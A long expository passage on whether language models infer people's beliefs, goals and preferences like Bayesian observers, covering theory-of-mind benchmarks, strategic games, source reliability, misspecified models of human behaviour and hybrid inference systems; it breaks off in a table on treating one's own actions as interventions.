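Recent models do better on questions about beliefs and intentions than on questions about desires and knowledge. *Social-R1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 93 per cent on beliefs and 87 per cent on intentions, but only 66 per cent on desires and 63 per cent on what characters know. The older o3 scored similarly, at 93, 85, 71 and 63 per cent. Prompting GPT-5.2 to reason step by step barely changed its overall score, although it raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 60 to 70 per cent.

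Models' performance also varies with the type of story. *OmniToM* (2026) tests whether models can state characters' beliefs explicitly. On one of its measures, GPT-5 scored 89 per cent on false-belief stories and 73 per cent on faux pas stories, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 and 79 per cent. The size of the gap depends on the task, however. When the models had to classify what the beliefs were about, GPT-5 scored 87 and 84 per cent.

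These scores come after several years of dispute. The psychologist Michal Kosinski began the dispute in 2023 by reporting that models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests designed for children without being trained to. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, he regarded theory of mind as a by-product of learning language, and other researchers soon objected. Tomer Ullman replied that year with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one common story, a bag contains popcorn but its label reads "chocolate", and a character who reads the label expects chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn and should know what the bag contains, but a model that has memorised the usual story will still answer "chocolate".

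Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs but worse at recognising a faux pas. The faux-pas stories imply but never state that the speaker did not know something, so the reader has to infer it. GPT-4 tended to answer that there was not enough information. It did much better when the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know. Its original answers reflected a tendency to avoid definite conclusions more than a failure to infer what the speaker knew.

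That finding separates a model's belief from its threshold for reporting it. A model might assign a probability of 0.85 to the speaker not knowing and still not state it. Marking its answer wrong would treat it like a model that had inferred nothing about the speaker's knowledge.

The standard false-belief task also involves little inference from behaviour. The story states what the character saw, and the reader works forward from there to a belief and then to an action. Inverse planning works backward from actions to mental states, which was harder for Mistral-7B in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The standard stories leave little doubt about what the character believes, so the correct posterior is close to 0 or 1, and a test made up of them cannot show how a model handles uncertainty.

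### From stating a belief to acting on it

Language models have often stated correctly what a character knows and then failed to use it when predicting what the character does. For example, a model might correctly answer that a shopper does not know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, yet predict that she will put it back instead of paying for it. A Bayesian observer would not show this gap, because it predicts actions by averaging over the possible beliefs and goals behind them.

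Riemer and colleagues took this criticism further in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025). They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a particular partner during an interaction. Researchers usually assume that a person who predicts a partner correctly will also respond sensibly, but language models can predict correctly and still respond poorly. On this view, a test should let the model interact with a new partner and measure whether the model's choices become better suited to that partner.

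In an early example, GPT-4 played a game where two players do better if they choose the same option, though each prefers a different one. Taking turns is a fair solution. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 could describe this solution but did not follow it in play. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 began to alternate in the sixth round when experimenters made it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

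Later models have done better at adapting, but not in every test. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, asked models to predict what players with motives such as greed or dislike of risk would do. The best models were about as accurate as people. Unlike people, they did not improve over the rounds, and they failed to use what they had seen of a player's motives when the same player appeared in a different game. They seem to have had a good prior but not to have updated it, like the untrained models that Qiu and colleagues tested on real travellers.

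*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result with GPT-5. In one of the games, the model plays an employee who chooses to work or shirk, and an algorithm plays an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The algorithm learns from the employee's choices and anticipates how the employee will react. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. GPT-4.1 earned much less because it shirked nearly every time, but it matched human players when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

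The gains from this prompt do not always come from better predictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with it, although its predictions of the employer were worse than chance. Across the groups of players, those that switched between working and shirking more often earned more. A model can therefore earn more by switching more often, without predicting its opponent more accurately.

Sohail and colleagues fitted several strategies to the players' choices to find out what the players were tracking. A player using reinforcement learning repeats choices that have earned rewards. One using fictitious play estimates how often the opponent makes each choice and responds to that. One using influence play also considers how its own moves will affect what the opponent expects. Influence play fitted both people and GPT-5 best. Simulated influence players matched how often GPT-5 worked and what it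 earned, but they switched in only 43 per cent of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 53 per cent, so influence play does not fully describe GPT-5's behaviour.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves labeled by neutral letters, against opponents at three levels of reasoning. A level-0 opponent does not reason about the other player, a level-1 opponent tries to outguess a level-0 player, and a level-2 opponent tries to outguess a level-1 player. The best response is to reason exactly one level above the opponent. An observer who does not know the opponent's level can treat it as a latent variable and update the probability of each level after every round.

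GPT-5 beat the human average against all three opponents and did better against more sophisticated ones, while people did slightly worse. Sohail and colleagues also estimated players' beliefs about the opponent by fitting a model that tracks those beliefs as probabilities. Among the players who seemed to reason deeply enough for the comparison, both GPT-5 and people came to favour the correct level more than chance would predict, and GPT-5 favoured it more strongly.

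The researchers inferred these beliefs by fitting a model to the choices and did not measure them inside GPT-5. Once they penalised complexity, a model of a different strategy, reasoning about the opponent to a certain depth, fitted GPT-5's choices better. Players who more often reasoned at the right level did not score reliably higher. GPT-5's task was also easier in one respect, because it played each opponent in a separate game of 40 rounds, while people met all three in succession and had to notice the change. Still, GPT-5 earned more than people against several kinds of opponent within 40 rounds and with its weights fixed, so it must have learned something about them from the record of play.

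*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) introduced a test in which a model must give another agent a particular belief through its actions alone. Prolific, a company that collaborated on the work, argues that measuring this ability requires tests in which the model has to act.

### A motive described by somebody else

In all these tests, the model receives an accurate record of what happened, but people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a colleague give their own version of it. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Zorik Gekhman and Amir Taubenfeld, Google Research, November 2026) describes an evaluation of this situation. A simulated character with a hidden motive interacts with several others. One of the others, who represents the user, then tells the assistant what happened, and the assistant has to infer the motive. The experimenters assigned the motive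 in advance, so they know the right answer.

*AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a study in which researchers tested 12 models and released a dataset of more than 20,000 examples. The models were clearly more accurate when they could observe the whole interaction than when they relied on the user's account. Accuracy fell further when the researchers gave the simulated user a strong bias, and the assistant sometimes endorsed suspicions that had no basis in what had happened. The models also tended to need more detail than people to reach the right answer.

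Part of this loss is unavoidable, because an account leaves things out. A Bayesian observer would also be less accurate with a worse source, but would be less confident as well. It would treat the account as evidence about the events, and the events as evidence about the motive:

P(account | motive) = Σ P(account | events, narrator) × P(events | motive)

The sum is over the things that could have happened. Suppose that four in five colleagues who comment on someone's work mean to help, and the rest mean to undermine that person. A user complains that a colleague attacked their work. If this user would complain about 80 per cent of the colleagues who mean harm and 10 per cent of the helpful ones, the probability that the colleague means harm rises from 0.20 to 0.67. An insecure user might complain about 90 per cent of the colleagues who mean harm and 60 per cent of the helpful ones. The same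 complaint then raises the probability only to 0.27, so the observer should still think that the colleague is probably trying to help.

An assistant usually doesn't know how reliable the user is as a narrator, so it should infer that together with the colleague's motive. Asking follow-up questions, such as what exactly the colleague said, can help. But 凤凰网 reports that longer conversations did not necessarily solve the problem, because models tended to stay consistent with their earlier replies and could reinforce a mistaken first judgment. Repeated complaints from the same person are also weaker evidence than they seem. If they all come from the same insecurity, multiplying their likelihoods as if they were independent counts that insecurity against the colleague several times.

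Exam questions allow a more exact measurement of how a source's reliability affects a model's answers. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, stating that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was correct. They tested small Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM models. On average, a hint moved the log-odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount, regardless of the probability the model gave that answer without the hint.

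This is the form that a Bayesian update takes. With four possible answers, a source that is right with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, should multiply the odds of its suggestion by

r / [(1 − r) / 3]

The factor is 7 for a source that is right 70 per cent of the time and 1 for a source that guesses at random, so a guess should leave the odds unchanged. A hint from a source that is right only 10 per cent of the time should divide the odds by three. In the experiments, however, the models still shifted towards the hint when they were told in the prompt that the source was inaccurate or were warned not to trust it. They combined the hint with their prior in the right way but gave it the wrong weight. If larger assistants treat a user's interpretation of other people similarly, they will adopt it too readily even when the conversation contains good reasons for doubt.

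### Distinguishing a posterior from a good guess

Most of these tests score a single answer, which makes it hard to tell what probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Suppose the evidence in a set of stories makes one of two motives 70 per cent likely. An observer who always gives that motive a probability of 0.70 will name the right one in 70 per cent of the stories. An observer who gives it 0.99 will do equally well, as will a model that has merely learned which phrases tend to go with which motive. If the test scores probabilities instead, the calibrated observer has an average log loss of 0.88 bits and the overconfident one 2.00 bits.

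This difference shows up in stories with no certain answer. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) examines how models interpret ambiguous behaviour. In one of its examples, a friend responds to good news by saying "You should be proud of that achievement" in a flat voice, then turns back to her drink. She may be envious, tired or distracted. A good observer would spread its probability over these explanations, and a test that accepted only one would reward overconfidence.

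Where nobody can calculate the correct posterior, people's own graded judgments can serve as a reference. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, collected such judgments from 1,554 people in six experiments. Participants read about two people doing something together, such as eating from the same burrito, and judged how close the pair were or how much they wanted the food. The accompanying model assumes that pairs weigh the reward of an action against its effort and its discomfort, where

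discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk measures how much bodily or emotional exposure the action involves, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort.

An example with invented numbers shows why the grades matter. A pair can share the burrito bite by bite, fetch a knife or go without. Eating adds 2 to their utility, and fetching the knife subtracts 1. The discomfort of sharing subtracts 0.3 for close friends and 2.4 for colleagues. If pairs choose as Boltzmann-rational agents with a β of 1, friends share with probability 0.60 and colleagues with probability 0.15. For an observer who started at 0.50, seeing the pair share raises the probability that they are close friends to 0.80. If the nearest knife is far away and fetching it subtracts 4, more colleagues would put up with sharing, so the same action raises the probability only to 0.69.

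The most likely answer is "close friends" in both cases, so a test that scored only this answer could not distinguish an observer who took the knife into account from one who had learned that people who share food are close. Comparing the answer's probability in the two cases can distinguish them. Chen and colleagues used language models only to suggest alternative actions and rate their features, but experimenters could also ask a language model the observer's questions and check whether its judgments shift as people's do. This would test whether the model resembles people, who are not always good Bayesians, so it can complement an exact reference but not replace one.

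Another check is to add evidence step by step and see how a model's answer changes. A learned association between a phrase and a motive gives the same answer before and after a telling detail, whereas an observer who updates should shift by an amount that depends on how surprising the detail is under each hypothesis. Goal recognition tasks already present evidence this way, one action at a time. Gusmão and colleagues asked for a probability for every candidate goal but graded only the top-ranked goals, so their curves show whether a model's top-ranked goal was right but not whether its confidence was justified. In small worlds, planning programs can provide a reference for judging that confidence by calculating how well each goal explains the observed actions. Comparing all of a model's probabilities with this reference after each action would distinguish slow updating from a strong prior.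 A model that updates slowly would keep moving towards the answer, while one with a strong but well-founded prior would move by exactly the amount the evidence warrants.

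## How the assumed link between goals and behaviour can mislead

Bayes' rule takes the likelihood, the observer's assumption about how goals lead to actions, as given. An observer with the wrong likelihood can apply the rule perfectly and still be confidently wrong about what a person wants. Statisticians call this problem misspecification, which means that the process that produced the data is not among those the observer considers possible.

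### A walker who is less reliable than assumed

Suppose the observer in the café and library example assumes that β times the difference in value between a right and a wrong step is 2, when the walker's true figure is 0.5. If the walker has taken one more step towards the library than towards the café, the observer gives the library a probability of 0.88, but the correct probability is 0.62. With a lead of three steps, the observer gives 0.998, but the correct probability is 0.82. The observer expects to be wrong in about one such three-step case in 400, but is wrong in almost one in five.

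After a single step, the correct posterior has an average log loss of 0.96 bits, and the overconfident one has 1.27 bits. An observer who ignored the step and stayed at 0.5 would have a loss of exactly 1 bit, so the overconfident observer does worse on average than one who ignores the step.

The overconfident observer still favours the right destination whenever the correct observer does, provided both start from equal priors. Skalse and Abate (2024) cite a general version of this result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If an observer knows exactly how a Boltzmann-rational agent behaves and is wrong only about β, the inferred reward function still ranks all possible behaviours correctly.

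However, a wrong β can also change the observer's best guess when the priors are unequal and there is little evidence. If 80 per cent of walkers go to the café, one step towards the library raises the library's probability to 0.65 for the overconfident observer, when it should be 0.29.

One remedy is to infer β along with the goal, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of the infant videos does. If the observer considers β values of 2 and 0.5 equally likely, again with equal priors for the destinations, and sees steps towards the library, the café and the library, that sequence is 2.2 times as probable for the less reliable walker. Averaging over both values gives the library a probability of 0.70. This is much closer to the correct 0.62 for a walker with a β of 0.5 than the 0.88 the observer would get by assuming a β of 2. The remedy works only if the candidate values include one close to the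 true β.

### Errors that grow with the evidence

An observer who is wrong only about β will still identify the walker's destination eventually. Other errors get worse with more evidence. Suppose a shopper prefers coffee but buys tea three times because the shop has run out of coffee. An observer who thinks both were on the shelf, and who again uses a difference of 2, will assign a probability of 0.998 to her preferring tea. Each further purchase will make the observer more certain, although none of them is evidence of which drink she prefers.

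*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when an observer is wrong about a person's options. In one example, a shopper has no way to judge a cheaper product on its merits, and a robot that overlooks this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is, by their true preferences, the worst of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

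People also make systematic mistakes in planning. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent that looks only a few steps ahead, so it goes to a small nearby reward because it does not notice a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

Short-sightedness misleads an observer mainly when the observer doesn't account for it. In random environments and a driving task, the same study compared inference using the correct model of each irrationality with inference that always assumed a fairly reliable Boltzmann-rational agent. Assuming the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationalities did when the observer knew about them. Some irrationalities even made rewards easier to infer.

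### How much harm a small error can do

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate show that a nearly right one may not be good enough, even with unlimited data. They measure the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the function correctly ranks all ways of behaving. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts future rewards, or about how actions change the world, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large.

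Suppose, for example, that an observer assumes a walker values a reward one step later at 90 per cent of its present value. The walker's steps fit a reward function that gives 1 for reaching the library. They fit equally well if the function also gives 900 for entering a park and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it on the next step, because at a discount factor of 0.90 the later loss counts as 900 on entry and the two terms cancel. But if the walker's true discount factor is 0.91, the loss counts as 910, and the second function makes crossing the park a net loss of 10, ten times the reward for reaching the library. A system that adopted this function would steer the walker away from the park, even though the walker doesn't mind crossing it.

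Skalse and Abate also show that a small error in measuring the behaviour itself can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Two people who step towards the library 50.1 and 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. An observer with the correct likelihood would remain unsure for hundreds of thousands of steps about which of the two it was watching, whereas a method that returns a single best-fitting reward function has to pick one.

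Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also prove a negative result, that an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But their proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further assumption, they prove that

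E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour) ]

Here θ* is the true reward parameters and θ̃ is the inferred ones. The average on the left is over datasets, and the one on the right is over the situations the person encounters. Halving the error in the model of behaviour therefore halves the upper limit on the error in the reward.

The constant c comes from the assumption that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least a certain amount as the reward parameters change. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this rule. However, in their experiments with grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, for either simulated biases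 or real players.

Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is hard to interpret and that the squared distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they favour the same behaviour. But their own guarantees have to cover every conceivable reward function, including the one with the strange park. They acknowledge that considering fewer reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true one is still included. A language model's prior over goals presumably gives the strange park almost no weight. For such an observer, misjudging someone's options or habits is probably more dangerous than getting the discount rate slightly wrong.

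### Two explanations that no behaviour can separate

These errors would matter less if an observer could learn the right model of behaviour just by watching people. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this is impossible without further assumptions. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

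For any planner p, there is an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward function as p would treat its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R), and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R)

A walker who wants to reach the library and plans sensibly could take exactly the same steps as one who wants to avoid it and always does the opposite of what would help. In the Boltzmann formula for a single choice, β and the values both have opposite signs for the two walkers, so their product and every probability are the same. Each step is therefore equally likely under both explanations, and observing more steps never moves the odds between them from the prior odds.

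This problem is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer can resolve much of that ambiguity by watching the agent in enough different environments, but the two walkers would behave alike in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If an assistant knows only the person's behaviour, then whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits that behaviour.

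Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two changes of sign, so the shortest programs for the two pairs have nearly the same length. If they differ by three bits, and the prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, the prior favours the pair with the shorter program by only eight to one, and that pair could be the wrong one.

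Some absurd explanations do even better, such as that the person wants exactly what they do at every moment, or that they want nothing and just happen to act this way. Each requires little more than a description of the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that because it has to generate the same behaviour.

A realistic explanation seems to need more detail, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is therefore more complex than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their proofs cover the opposite pair and the absurd pairs, for programming languages in which operations such as changing a sign are short.

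### What can break the tie

People constantly infer each other's preferences, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which do not come from observing behaviour. One is that people's actions tend to favour what they want. The Boltzmann model makes this assumption by requiring β to be positive.

A Bayesian observer can assume that people act towards their goals without being certain of it. Suppose the observer gives a probability of 0.01 to a walker always working against their own goal. After two steps towards the library, the probability that the walker wants to go there is 0.97, compared with 0.98 without this doubt. Further steps cannot raise it above 0.99. The observer's doubt about the assumption stays exactly where it was in the prior, which is harmless if the prior is sensible.

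A second reply is that psychologists have identified many of the ways people fall short of rationality. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this knowledge can be used either by adding known biases to the model of behaviour by hand or by learning the model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention 2015 work by Evans and colleagues that inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Learning biases from data is harder. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn them from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

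An observer can ask the walker where they are going, but speaking is also behaviour, and a walker who always worked against their own goals would name the wrong place. The answer therefore helps only if the observer assumes that people mostly say what they mean. That assumption is much easier to defend than a complete theory of planning, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

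How an agent reaches a decision can also be evidence of its goals. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may be calling because she wants his money and has judged from the cards that she will win, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Seeing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner could help an observer tell which goal she has, but the observer would still have to know what each part of her reasoning represented.

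Language models may get their normative assumptions from text. Writers often describe what people want alongside what they do, and the two usually fit together, as when someone who wants to go to the library walks towards it. A model that predicts such text well will learn to connect actions with goals as writers do. This does not contradict the theorem, because the text contains human judgments about goals as well as records of behaviour. But a model that learns those judgments can also learn the mistakes in them.

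### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on predicting choices from preferences and on inferring preferences from choices. In the first task, the models predicted which of two gambles a person would take, such as $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. On 9,831 problems, Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

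People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices correlated with the rule at 0.94 and with the actual choices at 0.61. GPT-4-Turbo predicted people's choices best, at 0.64, and its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.93. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated less with both the rule (0.28) and people's choices (0.48), and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes ignored the probabilities of the outcomes. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people do.

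In the second task, the language models ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each showed a liking for a particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two others together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's and at 0.95 with that of a Bayesian model that assumes noisily rational choice. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlations were 0.87 with people and at most 0.74 with the Bayesian models. People's rankings correlated with those of the Bayesian models at 0.98 for sweets and up to 0.93 for shocks.

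People also assume that others are more rational than they are, and the models' inferences matched this assumption. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why a model's account of people can seem realistic even when the model predicts their behaviour poorly. They also point out that editing removes many mistakes from published text, which may lead models to overestimate how rationally people think.

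An observer who expects too much rationality can misread people's beliefs as well as their preferences. Suppose a traveller can buy a fixed ticket for £40, which costs another £100 if their plans change, or a flexible one for £60. The traveller thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a change, so the fixed ticket would cost £50 on average, but they buy the flexible one because they dislike risk. An observer who assumes that people minimise their expected cost will conclude that the traveller thinks the chance is at least 20 per cent.

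The second task compares only rankings. An observer who ordered the 47 choices correctly but was far too confident about each would still do well, so a good score is little evidence of the β that a model effectively assumes. The first task does not show how well people would have predicted the choices. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people expected others to be less swayed by risk than they are, so the models may share some of this error.

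Newer models may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. These experiments tested the models' own decisions, and a model that makes human-like choices will not necessarily expect others to make them. Shrestha and colleagues tested such expectations more directly and found that the best models predicted other players about as accurately as people did.

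### Writing the likelihood down

In-context learning leaves the likelihood hidden in the network's weights. Hybrid systems make it explicit. Gelpí and colleagues' system, LAIP, works as follows:

1. The language model lists possible preferences, such as "Japanese food first, then Chinese, then Mexican", and gives each a prior probability.
2. At each step, the model receives the person's position and what they can see from there. In a separate query for each hypothesis, it reasons about what someone with those preferences would do and assigns a probability to every available action.
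3. An ordinary program rescales these probabilities so that they sum to one for each hypothesis.
4. When the person acts, the program applies Bayes' rule, and the posterior becomes the prior for the next step.

In one test, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, sees that it is closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. The person probably wanted Japanese food most. Starting from equal priors on 20 hypotheses, LAIP gave this hypothesis a probability of 48 per cent. GPT-4o, the model inside LAIP, gave it 1 per cent when asked for the posterior directly and 12 per cent when told to reason step by step. Two other prompting methods, which have the model reason or reflect repeatedly, became more confident that the person preferred Chinese food, because the person ended up eating it.

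Gelpí and colleagues then used ten different walks to find out which part of the procedure helped. The table shows how closely each version's posteriors correlated with those of an exact Bayesian model.

| Language model | Full LAIP | Language model applies Bayes' rule to its listed likelihoods | All steps in one prompt | Ordinary step-by-step prompt | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
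| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

Most of GPT-4o's gain came from being told to work out the likelihoods. Once it had them, it applied Bayes' rule about as well as the program did, whereas the smaller models needed more help with the calculation. GPT-4o therefore had useful knowledge of how preferences lead to actions but did not use it when asked for the answer directly. A poor direct answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a good likelihood. These models also came out before long reasoning was common, and newer ones that reason at length can often compute a posterior without help.

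Explicit likelihoods can also help with the problem of limited options. In another test, Alice eats plain food when she is ill and fast food in a small town that sells nothing else, but chooses Thai food when she can choose freely. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37 per cent to Thai and Indian food, two of her true favourites, compared with 5 per cent for a direct answer. The direct answer gave 62 per cent to hypotheses that she likes comfort food, cheap food or simple home cooking. LAIP did better because its queries are about what Alice would have done in each situation. Someone who loves Thai food would also eat a burger in a small town that sells only burgers and doughnuts, so eating one there is almost no evidence of what she prefers.

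On a set of 300 harder problems about people searching for objects in a flat, LAIP raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34 to 67.5 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for people. But it helped little when the person being watched had a false belief. On those problems, GPT-4 scored 47 per cent with LAIP and 43 per cent without it, while people scored 77 per cent.

The correlations in the table measure agreement with an exact Bayesian model, which assumes that people take the most efficient route to their favourite restaurant with only a 1 per cent chance of a random move. A system that overestimated how rational people are would therefore correlate very well with it. LAIP takes its likelihoods from a language model, so any mistaken assumption in that model about how people behave directly affects the calculation.

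An explicit likelihood is at least easier to correct than one hidden in a network's weights, which nobody can adjust as precisely. If records show that walkers step the right way 62 per cent of the time, rather than the assumed 88, a programmer can raise each explicit likelihood ratio to the power of one quarter, which lowers a posterior of 0.88 to 0.62.

### Choosing what to include in the model

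LAIP's designers decided in advance that preferences and visibility mattered. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate this decision too. Their system starts with a small set of hidden variables, such as a goal. A language model proposes a few values for each variable and estimates how each depends on the others, and the system calculates the posterior. It then tries adding another variable, such as a belief, and keeps it if this raises the score

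U = −(entropy of the posterior) − α × (number of hidden variables)

where α sets the cost of complexity. If the score is still too low when no addition improves it, the system goes one step further back in the record of events and tries again.

AutoToM chooses which variables to include in its model, so the same program can handle very different questions, including what one person thinks another believes. But its score rewards certainty, and a wrong model can give a more certain answer than the right one. For the unreliable walker, the wrong posterior of 0.88 has an entropy of 0.53 bits and the right one of 0.62 has 0.96 bits, so a score based on entropy would favour the wrong one. AutoToM does not choose values of β, but leaving out a variable can have the same effect. An observer who does not consider that the coffee may have sold out will be very certain that the shopper likes tea. A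 safer test of a model of behaviour is how well it predicts the person's next actions.

### People as short programs

Much everyday behaviour is routine. Someone who waits for the green light before crossing the road need not be weighing up anything. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) therefore replaces the rational planner with a short computer program. Its method, ROTE, has a language model write many Python programs that could explain what an agent has done so far. ROTE weights the programs by Bayes' rule, giving probability 1 − ε to the action a program predicts and dividing ε among the others. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, each correct prediction raises a program's weight 45-fold relative to a program that predicted wrongly. ROTE then runs the most probable programs and combines their predictions.

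Jha and colleagues tested it on scripted agents in a grid world, on people playing in the same world, and on simulated household assistants run by language models. The table gives the highest percentage of actions that each method predicted correctly with any of three small language models.

| Agents | ROTE | Plain prompting | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52 | 34 | 20 |
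| People, several steps ahead | 33 | 18 | 16 |
| Household assistants, next action | 54 | 33 | 5 |

Random guessing among the six actions in the grid world would score 17 per cent, so plain prompting and AutoToM hardly predicted people's actions. AutoToM's results probably reflect the language models as much as the method. The models had only 8 to 16 billion parameters, and AutoToM scored zero on every task with two of the three.

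ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as other people did. Its predictions were more accurate than theirs for repetitive tasks but less accurate for tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The comparison favours ROTE, because the players had been asked to act out ten routines that the researchers had written as programs. Even so, the result shows that an observer can sometimes predict behaviour without assuming rationality. For example, a program can predict the moves of someone who patrols the edge of a grid without representing why patrolling is worth the effort.

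The programs also transferred to new layouts better than the other methods did, although they were less accurate there than in the original layouts. However, a program can predict what someone will do without identifying what they want. A program that only reproduces a routine is close to one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, in which the person wants nothing and just acts this way. If a commuter's usual road is closed, a program that lists the usual turns does not show where they need to go. ROTE can also write programs that search for a target, and these do contain a goal. When Jha and colleagues forced the programs into a strict routine of fixed states, predictions for the household assistants became worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such goal-directed agents better.

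## What changes when the observer also acts

A model that only reads a record of someone's behaviour can treat every action in it as evidence, but when the model gives advice or plays a game, the record also includes its own actions, which are not evidence of what anyone else wants. The other people or agents may also learn how the model draws inferences and change their behaviour in response.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

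Suppose a sequence model trains on records of guides who lead visitors to either the café or the library. Each visitor privately tells the guide where they want to go, so the record contains only the guide's steps and the visitor's remarks. Guides step the right way with probability 0.88. When the model reads that a guide has stepped towards the library, it should raise its probability that the visitor wants the library from 0.5 to 0.88, because the guide knew the destination.

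Now suppose the model guides a new visitor who hasn't said where they want to go. To choose its first step, it predicts what a guide would do, gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and happens to step toward the library. If it then interprets its own step as it would a guide's, it will raise the probability that the visitor wants the library to 0.88, and to 0.98 after a second step in that direction. It would then be almost certain based only on its own steps, which carry no information about what the visitor wants.

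Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. The remedy they propose is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which they write as do(a). With g for the goal, a for the action and o for what the model observes afterwards, the two ways of updating are

action as evidence: P(g | a, o) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g) × P(o | g, a)

action as intervention: P(g | do(a), o) ∝ P(g) × P(o | g, a)

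The intervention drops the factor P(a | g), the probability that a guide who knew the goal would take this action. The model can still learn from the effects of its action. Suppose the visitor comments only after the second step, objecting with probability 0.7 if the model is going the wrong way and 0.2 if it is going the right way.

| What has happened | Library, own steps as evidence | Library, own steps as interventions |
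|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One step towards the library | 0.88 | 0.50 |
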